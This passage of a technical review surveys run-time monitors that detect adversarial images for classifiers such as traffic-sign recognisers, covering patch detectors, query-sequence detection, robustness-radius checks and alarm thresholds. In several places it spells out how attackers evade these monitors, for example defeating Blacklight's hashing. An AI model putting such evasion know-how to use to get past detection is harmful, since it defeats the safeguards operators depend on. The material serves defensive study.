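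Pasting works only if the patch fools the classifier on many different pictures. An attacker can instead design a patch for a single target, such as printed glasses that make the classifier mistake one person for someone else but may do nothing on other people's faces. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents TaintRadar, a monitor that covers the suspicious area in the original picture and checks how far the label falls in the classifier's ranking. If a patch makes the classifier label a banana as a toaster, covering the patch should send "toaster" far down the list.

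Covering an important part of a real toaster could do the same, so TaintRadar first narrows the area. It finds the nine labels whose scores rise most when it covers the original area, and calculates which parts of the picture were lowering each label's score. These parts tend to overlap on the patch in an attacked picture, but they are scattered in a clean one, so all nine share little area. TaintRadar then uses noise to cover only the overlap, classifies the picture again and flags it if the original label drops more than a set number of places in the ranking (two in the ImageNet tests).

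| Test | SentiNet, true / false positive rate | TaintRadar, true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital patches on ImageNet photographs | 98.5% / 4.8% | 91.5–99.7% / 6.3% |
| Video of a banana beside a printed patch | 93.7% / 9.8% | 88.6% / 0.2% |
| Glasses on digital photographs of faces | 0.7% / 2% | 73.4% / 5.5% |
| Time per picture on the same machine | 7.73 s | 79 ms |

The first two SentiNet results come from Chou and colleagues, and the others come from a copy of SentiNet that Li and colleagues built. The patches and videos were not identical, so small differences in the results mean little. TaintRadar's range for digital patches applies to patches that Li and colleagues designed for a single size and placed in a corner. When they designed patches to work at several sizes, TaintRadar caught 80% to 100% of those placed in a corner and 79% to 96% of those placed in random positions.

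TaintRadar is roughly 100 times as fast as SentiNet, but it still takes 79 milliseconds, which is longer than two frames in the traffic-sign example. It could check only every third frame, and a single unchecked frame could put a false sign in the car's memory.

TaintRadar is also weaker when the attacker picks a label that the classifier already ranks second, because covering the patch then moves that label down by only one place, which is below the threshold. With patches built for one class of picture, this reduced the true positive rate to 68%. Road signs would give an attacker many such labels, because speed limit signs look alike. In a separate test, an attacker with full knowledge of TaintRadar and control of 7% of the picture succeeded on 25% of pictures.

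Li and colleagues describe a more basic obstacle for road signs. After software shrinks a sign to 32 by 32 pixels, a few scattered stickers become a few scattered pixels, which TaintRadar's heatmap is too coarse to locate. Chou and colleagues did test SentiNet on stop signs, but they used a network that had been tampered with during training so that a yellow flower on the sign triggered the wrong label. SentiNet caught 85% of the attacks and flagged 13% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this weaker result to a coarse heatmap.

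### Covering every possible patch position

A monitor can look for adversarial patches without heatmaps by masking one area of the image after another. It makes several copies of the image, each with a mask in a different place, so that at least one mask completely covers any patch up to a set size. It warns if the copies and the original do not all get the same label. According to Zhou and colleagues, nearly all existing detectors with a guarantee against patches use masks of this kind.

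To see why the guarantee holds, suppose a clean stop sign gets the label "stop" under every mask. An attacker adds a patch, and the classifier returns "speed limit 30". One mask hides the whole patch, so the masked copy is identical to the clean sign under the same mask and still gets the label "stop". This label disagrees with "speed limit 30", so the monitor warns.

With nine masks, the monitor has to classify ten pictures instead of one, which is feasible for a small classifier that can process them together. False alarms may be a bigger problem. A mask over the "3" of a speed-limit sign leaves a zero that could belong to several limits, so the classifier may well change its answer on a clean picture.

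*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) addresses this kind of weakness by training the sign classifier on masked pictures. It also uses the masks to recover the right label instead of flagging the picture. If the masked copies disagree, the program applies a second mask to each copy in the minority. If one of those copies keeps its label under every second mask, the program outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label. If a clean picture gets the right label under every pair of masks, no patch within the assumed size can change the result. With nine masks, checking this takes 45 classifications, counting each mask paired with itself. Unlike most monitors, the method requires retraining the classifier.

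Masks of this kind protect against one patch of limited size. If an attacker spreads several stickers across the sign, at least one may remain visible whichever mask is applied.

### Patch detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made patch detectors more capable but mostly not faster. The detector in *SpaNN* (2025) can handle several patches because it applies a range of thresholds to the heatmap instead of one. On ImageNet photographs, it caught more attacks with fewer false alarms than the other detectors tested, except on single patches, where one called Themis did better.

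*Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) combines a database of known patches with a large vision-language model. Its accuracy ranged from 79% to 98% depending on the model, compared with 49% for JPEG compression. The lower figure for JPEG suggests that many patches survive compression. Processing each image took about two seconds. That could suit a service that moderates uploads, but a car would receive 60 more frames before it had the result for the first.

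Even *PatchBlock* (2026), a lightweight method designed for small devices, would be too slow for the car. It removes the effect of a patch from the picture instead of flagging it. In tests on detecting people, it took 0.33 seconds per picture on a laptop and 1.38 seconds on a small computer of the kind used in robots.

Some detectors may only learn what their training patches look like. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) tests this with a model that controls a robot from camera images. One detector caught every example of the patch it was trained on, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. It also flagged every patch of random noise, but only 6% of plain white patches and 2% of black ones. Plain patches may be harmless, so missing them is not necessarily a fault. The reaction to noise is more worrying because it suggests that the detector responds to texture, not to whether the patch controls the robot.

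These detectors are difficult to compare. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) points to a lack of shared datasets for testing patch detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) argues that how accurately a defense locates patches is a poor basis for comparison, and instead measures how often the attack still succeeds. None of these results shows that a detector can reliably flag patches on small road signs within 33 milliseconds.

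### Comparing each query with earlier ones

All the detectors so far examine one picture at a time. A black-box attack can also be detected from its sequence of queries, because finding an adversarial example takes many attempts. The attack program sends a picture, records the classifier's output, changes the picture slightly and tries again. Any one of these queries may look harmless, but together they form a long series of near-copies.

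*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) traces the idea of examining the sequence of queries back to account-based detection, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner published in 2020. A network condenses each picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The service compares each new list with earlier ones from the same account and flags the account if too many are close. An attacker can get around this by spreading the queries over several accounts.

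A system called Blacklight closes that gap by comparing each query with earlier queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, divides them into short windows and computes a hash of each window. If many hashes match those of an earlier image, it flags the query.

The rounding lets Blacklight recognise near-copies. Suppose it divides each value by 50 and rounds down, so a window of four values, (103, 118, 121, 160), becomes (2, 2, 2, 3). If the attacker changes the values to (106, 115, 124, 157), the result is the same and the hash still matches. But if the attacker then adds 50 to one value, giving (106, 115, 174, 157), the result is (2, 2, 3, 3) and the hash no longer matches. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one value in every window this way, while keeping the whole picture similar enough for the attack to continue.

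Blacklight also has trouble with ordinary video. Consecutive frames from a fixed camera pointed at a street share nearly all of their background and differ only by sensor noise and a few moving objects. A program that looks only for near-copies cannot distinguish these frames from an attacker's queries. A camera on a car waiting at a stop sign would produce 300 such frames in ten seconds.

Lee and colleagues use the classifier's answers to tell the two apart. An attack program chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift steadily. For a fixed camera, they expect the probability to go up and down without a pattern. Their method has two phases:

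1. The monitor looks for similar pictures with a variant of Blacklight's method. It uses coarser rounding and adds secret random numbers, so an attacker can't easily work out which change would avoid a match. It groups similar queries into sequences.
2. Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, the monitor takes the label of the first picture and lists the probability of that label for every picture in the sequence. It flags the sequence if these probabilities depend on one another over time.

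Phase 2 uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for such dependence. For *n* queries, it calculates

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

where *r*ₖ is the correlation between probabilities *k* queries apart and *h* is the largest gap considered. If the probability falls by the same amount at each of 15 queries, *r*₁ is 0.8. With *h* = 1, *Q* is 11.7, a value that random variation would reach or exceed only about 0.06% of the time. The monitor's limit is 2.5%, so it flags the sequence. If *r*₁ is only 0.1, *Q* is 0.18, which random variation would exceed about two-thirds of the time, and the monitor lets the sequence pass.

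Lee and colleagues tested 100 sequences of 50 queries for each type. The attacks came from five black-box programs. For tuned Blacklight, Lee and colleagues chose settings for the best overall accuracy. Each cell gives the number of sequences flagged, first for small photographs and then for ImageNet photographs.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Tuned Blacklight | Two-phase method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
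| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Consecutive camera frames | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The two-phase method detected attacks hidden among thousands of other pictures after an average of about 20 queries for small photographs and 45 for ImageNet. Two of the attack programs normally need at least 20,000 queries, so the operator would have plenty of time to respond, for example by blocking the account. Detection would also usually come early in the faster attacks that NIST describes, which use fewer than 1,000 queries.

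They also tried OARS, an attack that first probes the detector to find how much noise each query needs to avoid a match. OARS produced no adversarial example within 50,000 queries against phase 1 alone, but against Blacklight on ImageNet it succeeded on 35% or 55% of pictures, depending on the attack program.

The monitor needs little computing power or memory. On a server without a graphics card, processing about 30,000 queries took one minute for small photographs and two and a half minutes for ImageNet images, or roughly 2 and 5 milliseconds per query. Memory use peaked at about 25 megabytes. To save space, the monitor discards the sequences that have gone longest without a new query, so an attacker on a busy service might avoid detection by waiting between queries.

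The camera results may not hold for a moving car. As the car approaches a stop sign, the sign looks larger and clearer, and the probability of "stop" will often rise steadily from frame to frame. Phase 2 would probably treat that rise as the drift of an attack. The method suits an upload service much better, because the attacker has to send queries to the operator's computers.

A detector that compares successive queries detects the search for an adversarial example, not the finished image. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can do the whole search privately and upload one image, which leaves the detector no earlier queries to compare it with. An attacker can also search privately by using a substitute classifier or, if the classifier runs in a car, by buying the same model of car and experimenting on it at home.

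## Measuring how close each image lies to a change of label

An attacker who searches for an adversarial image in private still has to submit it. If the attack has worked, the clean original lies within the perturbation budget of the submitted image and has a different label. A monitor can therefore check each incoming image and flag it if some change within the budget would alter its label.

Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, explain why an image that passes this check cannot be a successful attack. An image passes if the classifier gives the same label to every image within the attack budget of it. If it was made by attacking a clean image within that budget, the clean image is one of these and has the same label, so the attack did not change the label. This argument holds for any clean image, including a new photograph,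 whereas stored regions fail on new photographs.

In the two-pixel example, the best stored box missed the attacked picture (0.45, 0.58). The picture's values add up to 1.03, so lowering each by 0.015 brings it to the dividing line. The monitor flags the picture because this change is well within the budget of 0.2. It also flags a genuine speed-limit sign at (0.60, 0.65), which reaches the line when each value is lowered by 0.125. But if an attacker exceeds the budget and turns the stop sign at (0.4, 0.4) into (0.8, 0.8), the monitor does not flag the result, because it is 0.3 from the line.

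### Computing a radius for each image

The distance from an image to the nearest change of label is its robustness radius. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed it with a verifier that checks whether every image within a given distance gets the same label. Using binary search, they needed about nine checks to find a radius to within 0.001, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel value.

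An exact verifier took 11 seconds per query on a digit classifier with only 100 neurons. A faster verifier that uses looser bounds took about a quarter of a second. When it computed a radius above zero, that radius was between 44% and 100% of the exact one.

A monitor with a fixed threshold needs only one check per image. On a larger digit classifier, a threshold of 0.01 flagged 3% of correctly classified images and 75% of ordinary mistakes. It also flagged 95% of FGSM attacks with changes of up to 0.1, and all attacks from CW and HopSkipJump, a black-box method. Each figure comes from 100 images. One check took 0.23 seconds, about the time of seven camera frames.

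The guarantee described above doesn't apply to these results. The FGSM changes were up to ten times the threshold, so the clean originals could lie well outside the area the verifier checked. The monitor caught the attacks only because they ended close to a boundary. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would restore the guarantee, but no image had a computed radius above about 0.04, so the monitor would flag every image.

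On small colour photographs, even the looser test failed against FGSM. The average radius was 0.0017 for correctly classified pictures and 0.0016 to 0.0017 for attacked ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's low accuracy of 74%. They also expect attackers to have trouble producing pictures with large radii, but they did not test this.

A rough estimate of the radius takes much less time. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, calculate the direction in which a small change most quickly weakens the current label, take one tiny step that way and extrapolate. If "stop" leads "speed limit 30" by 0.2 and a step of 0.01 cuts the lead to 0.15, the lead should vanish after a step of 0.04. The method processed 825 photographs a second, compared with 952 for reading off the classifier's highest probability. To catch 95% of ordinary mistakes, it had to reject 16% of correctly classified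 photographs, against 34% for the highest probability. Both figures are for a classifier trained to suit the method, and Yan and Weng did not test it on attacks. The estimate is too high whenever a boundary lies closer in some other direction, so it can't guarantee that every smaller change leaves the label the same.

### Cascades of fast and exact checks

Mangal and Păsăreanu try to keep the guarantee without paying for an exact check on every image. Their cascade has three steps:

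1. A fast check tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the label. If it succeeds, the monitor accepts the image.
2. Otherwise, an attack program looks for a change that does alter the label. If it finds one, the monitor flags the image.
3. If the attack fails too, an exact verifier decides.

The cascade was tested on handwritten digits and on a network that predicts a driver's alertness from sensor readings such as eye movement and heart rate. Perturbation budgets are measured in Euclidean distance.

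| Data and budget | Fast check accepts | Attack finds a change | Exact verifier decides | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits, 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver alertness, 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Driver alertness, 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.90% | 1.23% |

Some cases stay undecided because the exact verifier handles boxes, not Euclidean balls, and must use one box inside each ball and one around it.

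Mangal and Păsăreanu include the exact verifier to prevent unnecessary alarms, but it prevented almost none. It found a label change for every digit picture on which it reached a decision, and it cleared only 0.02% of the driver inputs at the smaller budget and none at the larger. A monitor that ran only the fast check and flagged everything else would have made nearly the same decisions without risking a long wait for the exact verifier.

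The fast check did so well because the networks were trained for it. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) builds the check into training and describes running it on such networks as "essentially free". On an ordinary classifier, the fast check would rarely succeed, and the later steps would have to handle most images. A more precise middle step might help, such as the check for Euclidean budgets in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz et al., 2021), which runs on graphics cards and is orders of magnitude faster than exact verifiers.

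A cascade can also combine several fast verifiers and leave out the exact one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) used a quick verifier first, then a slower, tighter one on the pictures the first could not settle. On a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, this cut the total time from 156 to 72 minutes. It also raised the share of pictures proven safe from 22% to 36%, because the slower verifier alone failed to finish on some. These times are for testing a network before deployment, and nothing suggests that the slower verifier could keep up with a camera.

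Exact verification is also improving slowly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still measures robustness radii on handwritten digits, where reusing earlier computations made the calculation 1.3 times as fast.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture, avoids verifiers altogether. If a share *p* of the copies gets the winning label, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with a Euclidean length below

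$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and a share of 80% gives 0.21. A monitor with a budget of 0.3 would accept the first picture and flag the second. In practice *p* has to be a cautious estimate, because the monitor sees only a sample of the possible noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this as a detector, using 576 noisy copies of each image. Detection took 0.44 seconds for a small image and 3.8 seconds for an ImageNet one. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 53% of attacks and flagged 60% of clean images.

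The monitor missed so many attacks because the guarantee covers the vote among noisy copies of the image, not the label that the deployed classifier returns. An attack can fool the classifier while the noisy copies still agree on the right label, in which case the radius is large and the monitor raises no alarm. A stricter version that also checks whether the classifier's label matches the vote caught 95% of attacks but flagged 94% of clean pictures. Many of these false alarms occurred because the classifier had not been trained on noisy pictures. After such training, the stricter version caught 94% of attacks and flagged 31% of clean pictures.

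The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 512 copies used for the estimate agree, the monitor can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is at least 98.7%, which gives a radius of about 0.55. At any larger budget it has to flag every image, which fits the jump in false alarms on ImageNet from 51% at a budget of 0.5 to 100% at 0.6.

### From the margin to a rule for flagging

Zhang and colleagues start from the classifier's margin, which they can compute without search or sampling. They combine it with a Lipschitz constant *L*, for which changing an image by a Euclidean distance *d* changes the list of scores by at most *L* × *d*.

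Suppose "stop" leads by 0.1 on a clean picture, and "speed limit 30" leads by 0.2 after an attack. The gap between those two scores has shifted by at least 0.3. The shortest way to shift it is to lower one score by 0.15 and raise the other by 0.15, which moves the list of scores by √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, or 0.3/√2. In general, if *q* is the margin, *x* the clean picture, *x̂* the attacked one and δ the change,

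$$q(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert - q(x)$$

The further the clean picture was from a change of label, the smaller the margin that an attack can reach on the other side.

The monitor never sees *x*, so it doesn't know *q*(*x*). But a margin can't be negative, and the least favourable case is *q*(*x*) = 0. For a budget ε, the monitor therefore flags an incoming picture *z* whenever

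$$q(z) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

With *L* = 1 and a budget of 0.3, the limit is 1.414 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the monitor flags every image with a margin up to about 0.42 and accepts the rest. If a clean image has a margin of 0.3, an attack can give it a margin of at most 0.12 on the wrong side of the boundary, which the monitor flags. If the clean image's margin is above 0.42, no attack within the budget can change the label.

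This rule catches every successful attack within the budget, however it was produced and whatever the attacker knows. It needs a classifier whose constant *L* is known, such as SortNet, which is designed so that *L* is 1. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the rule caught every attack, but its false positive rate rose with the budget, from 10.5% at 0.1 to 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with a baseline that flags a picture when SortNet's proven radius is below the budget. At a budget of 0.3, the baseline flagged 59% of clean pictures, nearly twice as many as their rule. Yet the standard formula for the proven radius is *q*(*z*)/(√2 *L*), so the two rules should flag the same pictures. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the apparent improvement, which may come from some other difference in the set-up.

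### Estimating the constant for an ordinary classifier

Most classifiers have no useful known constant. An engineer can calculate an upper bound on the constant by multiplying the bounds for each layer, but in a deep network the product becomes very large. With a product of 1,000 and a budget of 0.1, the monitor's threshold would be 141, and it would probably flag every image.

Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the constant near each picture. Their simpler detector works as follows:

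1. It attacks the incoming picture *z* itself, taking up to ten steps within the budget and stopping if the label changes. Call the result *z*′.
2. It measures the margin of *z*′ with respect to the label of *z*, so that *q*(*z*′) is negative if the label has changed.
3. It estimates the constant as

$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\max(\lVert z - z'\rVert,\ \varepsilon)}$$

4. It flags the picture if *q*(*z*) + *q*(*z*′) ≤ √2 *L*′ε.

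The search stays within the budget, so the larger of the two distances in step 3 is always ε, and the right-hand side in step 4 is *q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′). The Lipschitz constant therefore cancels out, and the condition reduces to *q*(*z*′) ≤ 0. This means the detector flags a picture when its own attack changes the label. This is the attack step of Mangal and Păsăreanu's cascade, used alone.

Detection is no longer guaranteed, because a ten-step search may not find a label change within the budget, even though a successful attack always has one there in the clean original. An exact check on the same classifier would raise at least as many false alarms, since every clean image that the simpler detector flags really is within the budget of a label change.

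A refined version also climbs from *z* to a nearby picture *z̃* with a larger margin, which Zhang and colleagues call the local centroid. It estimates the constant from *z̃* and *z*′, then flags the picture if

$$\lVert \tilde{z} - z\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{q(\tilde{z}) + q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,L'} - \varepsilon$$

The idea is that an image just past a boundary has a long way to climb. This version also flags every image whose label changes during the search, so the two versions usually behave alike.

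### Detection rates, false alarms and time

The table shows results for ordinary classifiers under the BIM attack. Each cell gives the simpler detector's result first and the centroid version's second. The certified share is the fraction of successful attacks whose estimate was large enough to satisfy the theory.

| Classifier | Budget | True positive rate | False positive rate | Certified share |
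|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.05 | 100 / 100% | 15.3 / 15.6% | 63.2 / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100 / 100% | 29.5 / 29.9% | 76.4 / 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.3 | 100 / 100% | 74.8 / 75.8% | 83.4 / 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100 / 100% | 92.7 / 93.6% | 82.6 / 78.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5 / 99.7% | 9.0 / 9.4% | 20.4 / 63.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6 / 99.3% | 34.4 / 32.8% | 38.1 / 80.4% |
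| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8 / 99.8% | 54.8 / 53.5% | 41.9 / 76.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4 / 100% | 2.8 / 3.6% | 35.1 / 63.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 98.0 / 99.3% | 25.0 / 26.6% | 58.8 / 77.5% |

The perfect scores on CIFAR-10 come from about 500 successful attacks per budget, which is enough to be 95% confident that the method catches at least 99.4% of attacks of the same kind. The problem is false alarms, since a false positive rate of 30% at a budget of 0.1 would produce about 540 a minute in the traffic-sign example. None of these tests used road signs, however.

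A budget of 0.1 is also very small. It lets an attacker change about 650 of the 3,072 values in a small photograph by one brightness level each. For an ImageNet photograph, the limit is still about 650 values, but out of 150,528, so the lower false positive rates on ImageNet partly reflect a weaker attacker.

Detectors without any guarantee can flag far fewer clean pictures. ContraNet, which trains a second network to reconstruct the picture from its label and measures the mismatch, caught 85% of CIFAR-10 attacks at a budget of 0.5 and flagged 9% of clean pictures. The detectors in the table caught all of the attacks but flagged 93% of clean pictures. This comparison does not include attackers who know about ContraNet.

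Changing the classifier helps more than changing the detector. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked pictures, which moves clean pictures away from the boundaries. The centroid version's false positive rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2% at a budget of 0.5, and from 29.9% to 7.6% at 0.1, while still catching at least 99% of attacks. The simpler detector caught only 94.9% at 0.1. Retraining removes the method's main convenience, which is that it needs no changes to the classifier. It also tends to reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the retrained classifier's accuracy.

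On one data-centre graphics card, the average times per picture were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler detector | 71 ms | 190 ms |
| Centroid version | 151 ms | 421 ms |
| Randomised smoothing | 437 ms | 3,757 ms |

All of these exceed the 33 milliseconds available per frame. Another comparison in the same paper lists 22 milliseconds for the simpler detector on CIFAR-10, which would fit, but the paper does not explain the difference. For uploads, where the limit is hundreds of milliseconds, either version is fast enough on small pictures.

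### What the certified share can tell an operator

For the simpler detector, an attack counts as certified if the estimate *L*′ is at least

$$L^* = \frac{q(\hat{x}) + q(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert}$$

This formula needs the clean picture *x*. Testers have it because they made the attack themselves, but a deployed monitor does not. Suppose an attacked picture arrives with a margin of 0.2, the monitor estimates *L*′ as 1.5, and the attacker has used the whole budget of 0.3. If the clean picture's margin was 0.3, *L*\* is 1.18 and the attack counts as certified, but if the margin was 0.6, *L*\* is 1.89 and the attack does not count as certified. The monitor receives the same picture in both cases, so it can't determine whether the attack is certified.

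A certified share of 76% describes attacks that the testers have already seen the monitor catch, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch 76% of future attacks. A more thorough search raised the share on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1 from 76% to 94%, but the monitor caught no additional attacks because it was already flagging them all. The search also added two percentage points to the false positive rate and increased the time from 71 to 183 milliseconds.

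### An attacker who knows the monitor

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who uses 100 steps to make the wrong label's margin as large as possible within the budget. On CIFAR-10, both versions still caught every successful attack. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, the simpler detector caught 87.4% and the centroid version 99.0%.

The paper instead emphasises that at most 2.8% of attempts both fooled the classifier and evaded the simpler detector. This rate is low partly because most attempts at the smaller budgets failed to fool the classifier. At a budget of 0.1, only 14.1% of attempts fooled it, and the simpler detector missed one in eight of those.

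The certified share fell much further than the detection rate. For the simpler detector on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, it fell from 76% under the ordinary attack to 9% under the adaptive one, so an operator who relied on the 76% would have depended on which program the attacker chose. The more thorough search raised the share to 98%.

The adaptive attack targeted the margin, which the theory addresses, but the simpler detector depends on whether its ten-step search changes the label. A more direct attack would look for a wrongly labelled image on which that search fails. As published, the search has no random element, so an attacker who has the classifier could run the search themselves, adjust the image until the search fails to change the label, and submit only that version. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Starting the search from several random points would make such an attack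 harder, but it would also take more time per image.

Their tests also kept the attacker within a small Euclidean budget. With a maximum-change budget of two brightness levels on CIFAR-10, the centroid version caught every attack but flagged 90.5% of clean pictures. A sticker on a road sign, which they list among the threats that Euclidean budgets can cover, is usually a much larger change. If a sticker covers 6 by 6 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture and shifts each colour value by half the brightness range, the change has a Euclidean length of 5.2, more than ten times the budget at which the monitor already flags 93% of clean photographs.

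## Setting the alarm threshold and the time limit

Most of the detectors described so far give each picture a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more clean pictures. The operator must also limit how long the monitor takes, because an alarm is useless once the car has acted on the label.

### Choosing a threshold from clean pictures

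Operators usually set the alarm threshold using only clean images, which they can collect without knowing which attacks will come. They choose what share of clean images the monitor may flag, score a large set of them, and set the threshold so that this share scores above it. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 1%, ten score above the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this method with a target of 2% for models that handle both images and text.

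A threshold that meets the target false-alarm rate on the pictures used to set it may produce more false alarms on new pictures. Suppose the target is 0.1% and the operator sets the threshold so that 50 of 50,000 clean pictures score above it. The rate on this set is exactly 0.1%, but the set is a random sample, so the true rate will be above 0.1% about half the time.

A safer rule lets fewer pictures through. For *n* clean pictures, a target rate α and an accepted risk δ of exceeding the target, the operator lets *m* pictures score above the threshold, where *m* is the largest number that satisfies

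$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \;\le\; \delta$$

With 50,000 pictures, a target of 0.1% and a risk of 5%, *m* is 38 instead of 50.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) applies this rule, with these numbers, to a monitor for a CLIP classifier. The monitor averages the scores of three small detectors that read the classifier's activations, and a separate linear formula has to confirm each alarm. The monitor flagged 27 of 100,000 new clean pictures.

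The rule needs many clean pictures. With 3,000 and the same target, *m* is zero, so the threshold is the highest clean score, and one odd picture can determine it. When Wan and Yang drew different sets of 3,000 pictures, the measured false positive rate varied between 0.007% and 0.036%. With sets of 20,000, it stayed between 0.024% and 0.031%.

The clean pictures used to set the threshold also have to resemble those the system will receive. Wan and Yang set one older detector's threshold on ordinary photographs, with a target false alarm rate of 0.5%, and it flagged 57% of clean satellite pictures. Setting the threshold on satellite pictures lowered the false alarm rate to 0.2%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 84% to 29%. In *RESCUE* (2026), which tests monitors for robots, a false alarm rate of 5% on the validation data rose to 26.5% in use. A threshold can also go out of date.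 *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports one whose false alarm rate drifted to 1.94 times the target.

### Why the area under the curve misleads

Many papers report only the AUC, which averages over every possible threshold, including ones at which the monitor flags half of all clean pictures. An operator uses one threshold, usually a strict one.

In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) measured how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes, and used this to separate familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. The AUC was 83.6%, but at a 1% false positive rate the measure caught only 2.8% of the house numbers. The bell-curve estimate used earlier for VisionGuard would have predicted about 17%, so that estimate can be far too optimistic at strict thresholds.

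The AUC also stays the same as attacks become rarer, even though a larger share of the alarms are then false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for language models that carry out tasks, not for images, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector with an AUC of 87.9% raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks.

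The false positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless cases. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of the difficult ones. A rate measured on clean, well-lit road signs would probably be too low for a road with dirty or half-hidden ones.

### False alarms in an hour of driving

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor in the traffic-sign example raises 18 false alarms a minute, or 1,080 an hour out of 108,000 frames.

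Suppose that one frame in 100,000 is adversarial and the monitor catches 99% of those. It then catches an average of 1.07 of the 1.08 adversarial frames each hour, and about one flag in 1,000 marks an adversarial frame.

In general, if a share π of frames is adversarial, the true positive rate is *t* and the false positive rate is *f*, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

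Improving *t* from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of flags that are real. For half the flags to be real, *f* has to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as the share of adversarial frames. At that rate the monitor would raise about one false alarm an hour. Even VoteAlign's *f* of 0.027% would mean 29 false alarms an hour, and about one flag in 28 would be real.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through similar cases for defences against faked audio and video. If 1% of interactions are attacks, and a defence stops 90% of them but also interrupts 1% of harmless interactions, then 47.6% of the interactions it interrupts are attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, it has to interrupt about a tenth as many harmless interactions to keep that share the same. The paper recommends reporting the share for a range of attack rates, because operators rarely know the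 true rate.

Raising the threshold helps only up to a point, because the monitor also misses more real attacks. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same problem in systems that flag people who match several suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches sharply reduces false alarms, but the share of flags that are correct may level off as the system starts to miss true targets.

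### Requiring several flagged frames

A sign stays in view for many frames, so the monitor could wait for several flags before raising an alarm. If clean frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the 1,080 false alarms an hour would fall to about one every nine hours. An attack that the monitor catches in 99% of frames would still trigger three flags in a row 97% of the time. If the monitor caught it in only 80% of frames, that would fall to 51%.

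A less strict rule asks for two flags in the last three frames. If each frame has an independent probability *p* of being flagged, the probability of an alarm in any three frames is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If *p*, the false positive rate per frame, is 1%, the chance that at least two of three frames are falsely flagged is 0.03%. At 30 frames a second, this would happen in about 32 groups of three frames an hour. Sateesan and Dushku build this two-of-three rule into their monitor. They also calculate that a four-of-six rule, with a per-frame false positive rate of 1.03%, would give one false alarm in 9.2 million frames, or about 85 hours at the same frame rate. They assume that false positives are independent between frames, and they recommend testing any such rule on clean frames in their original order.

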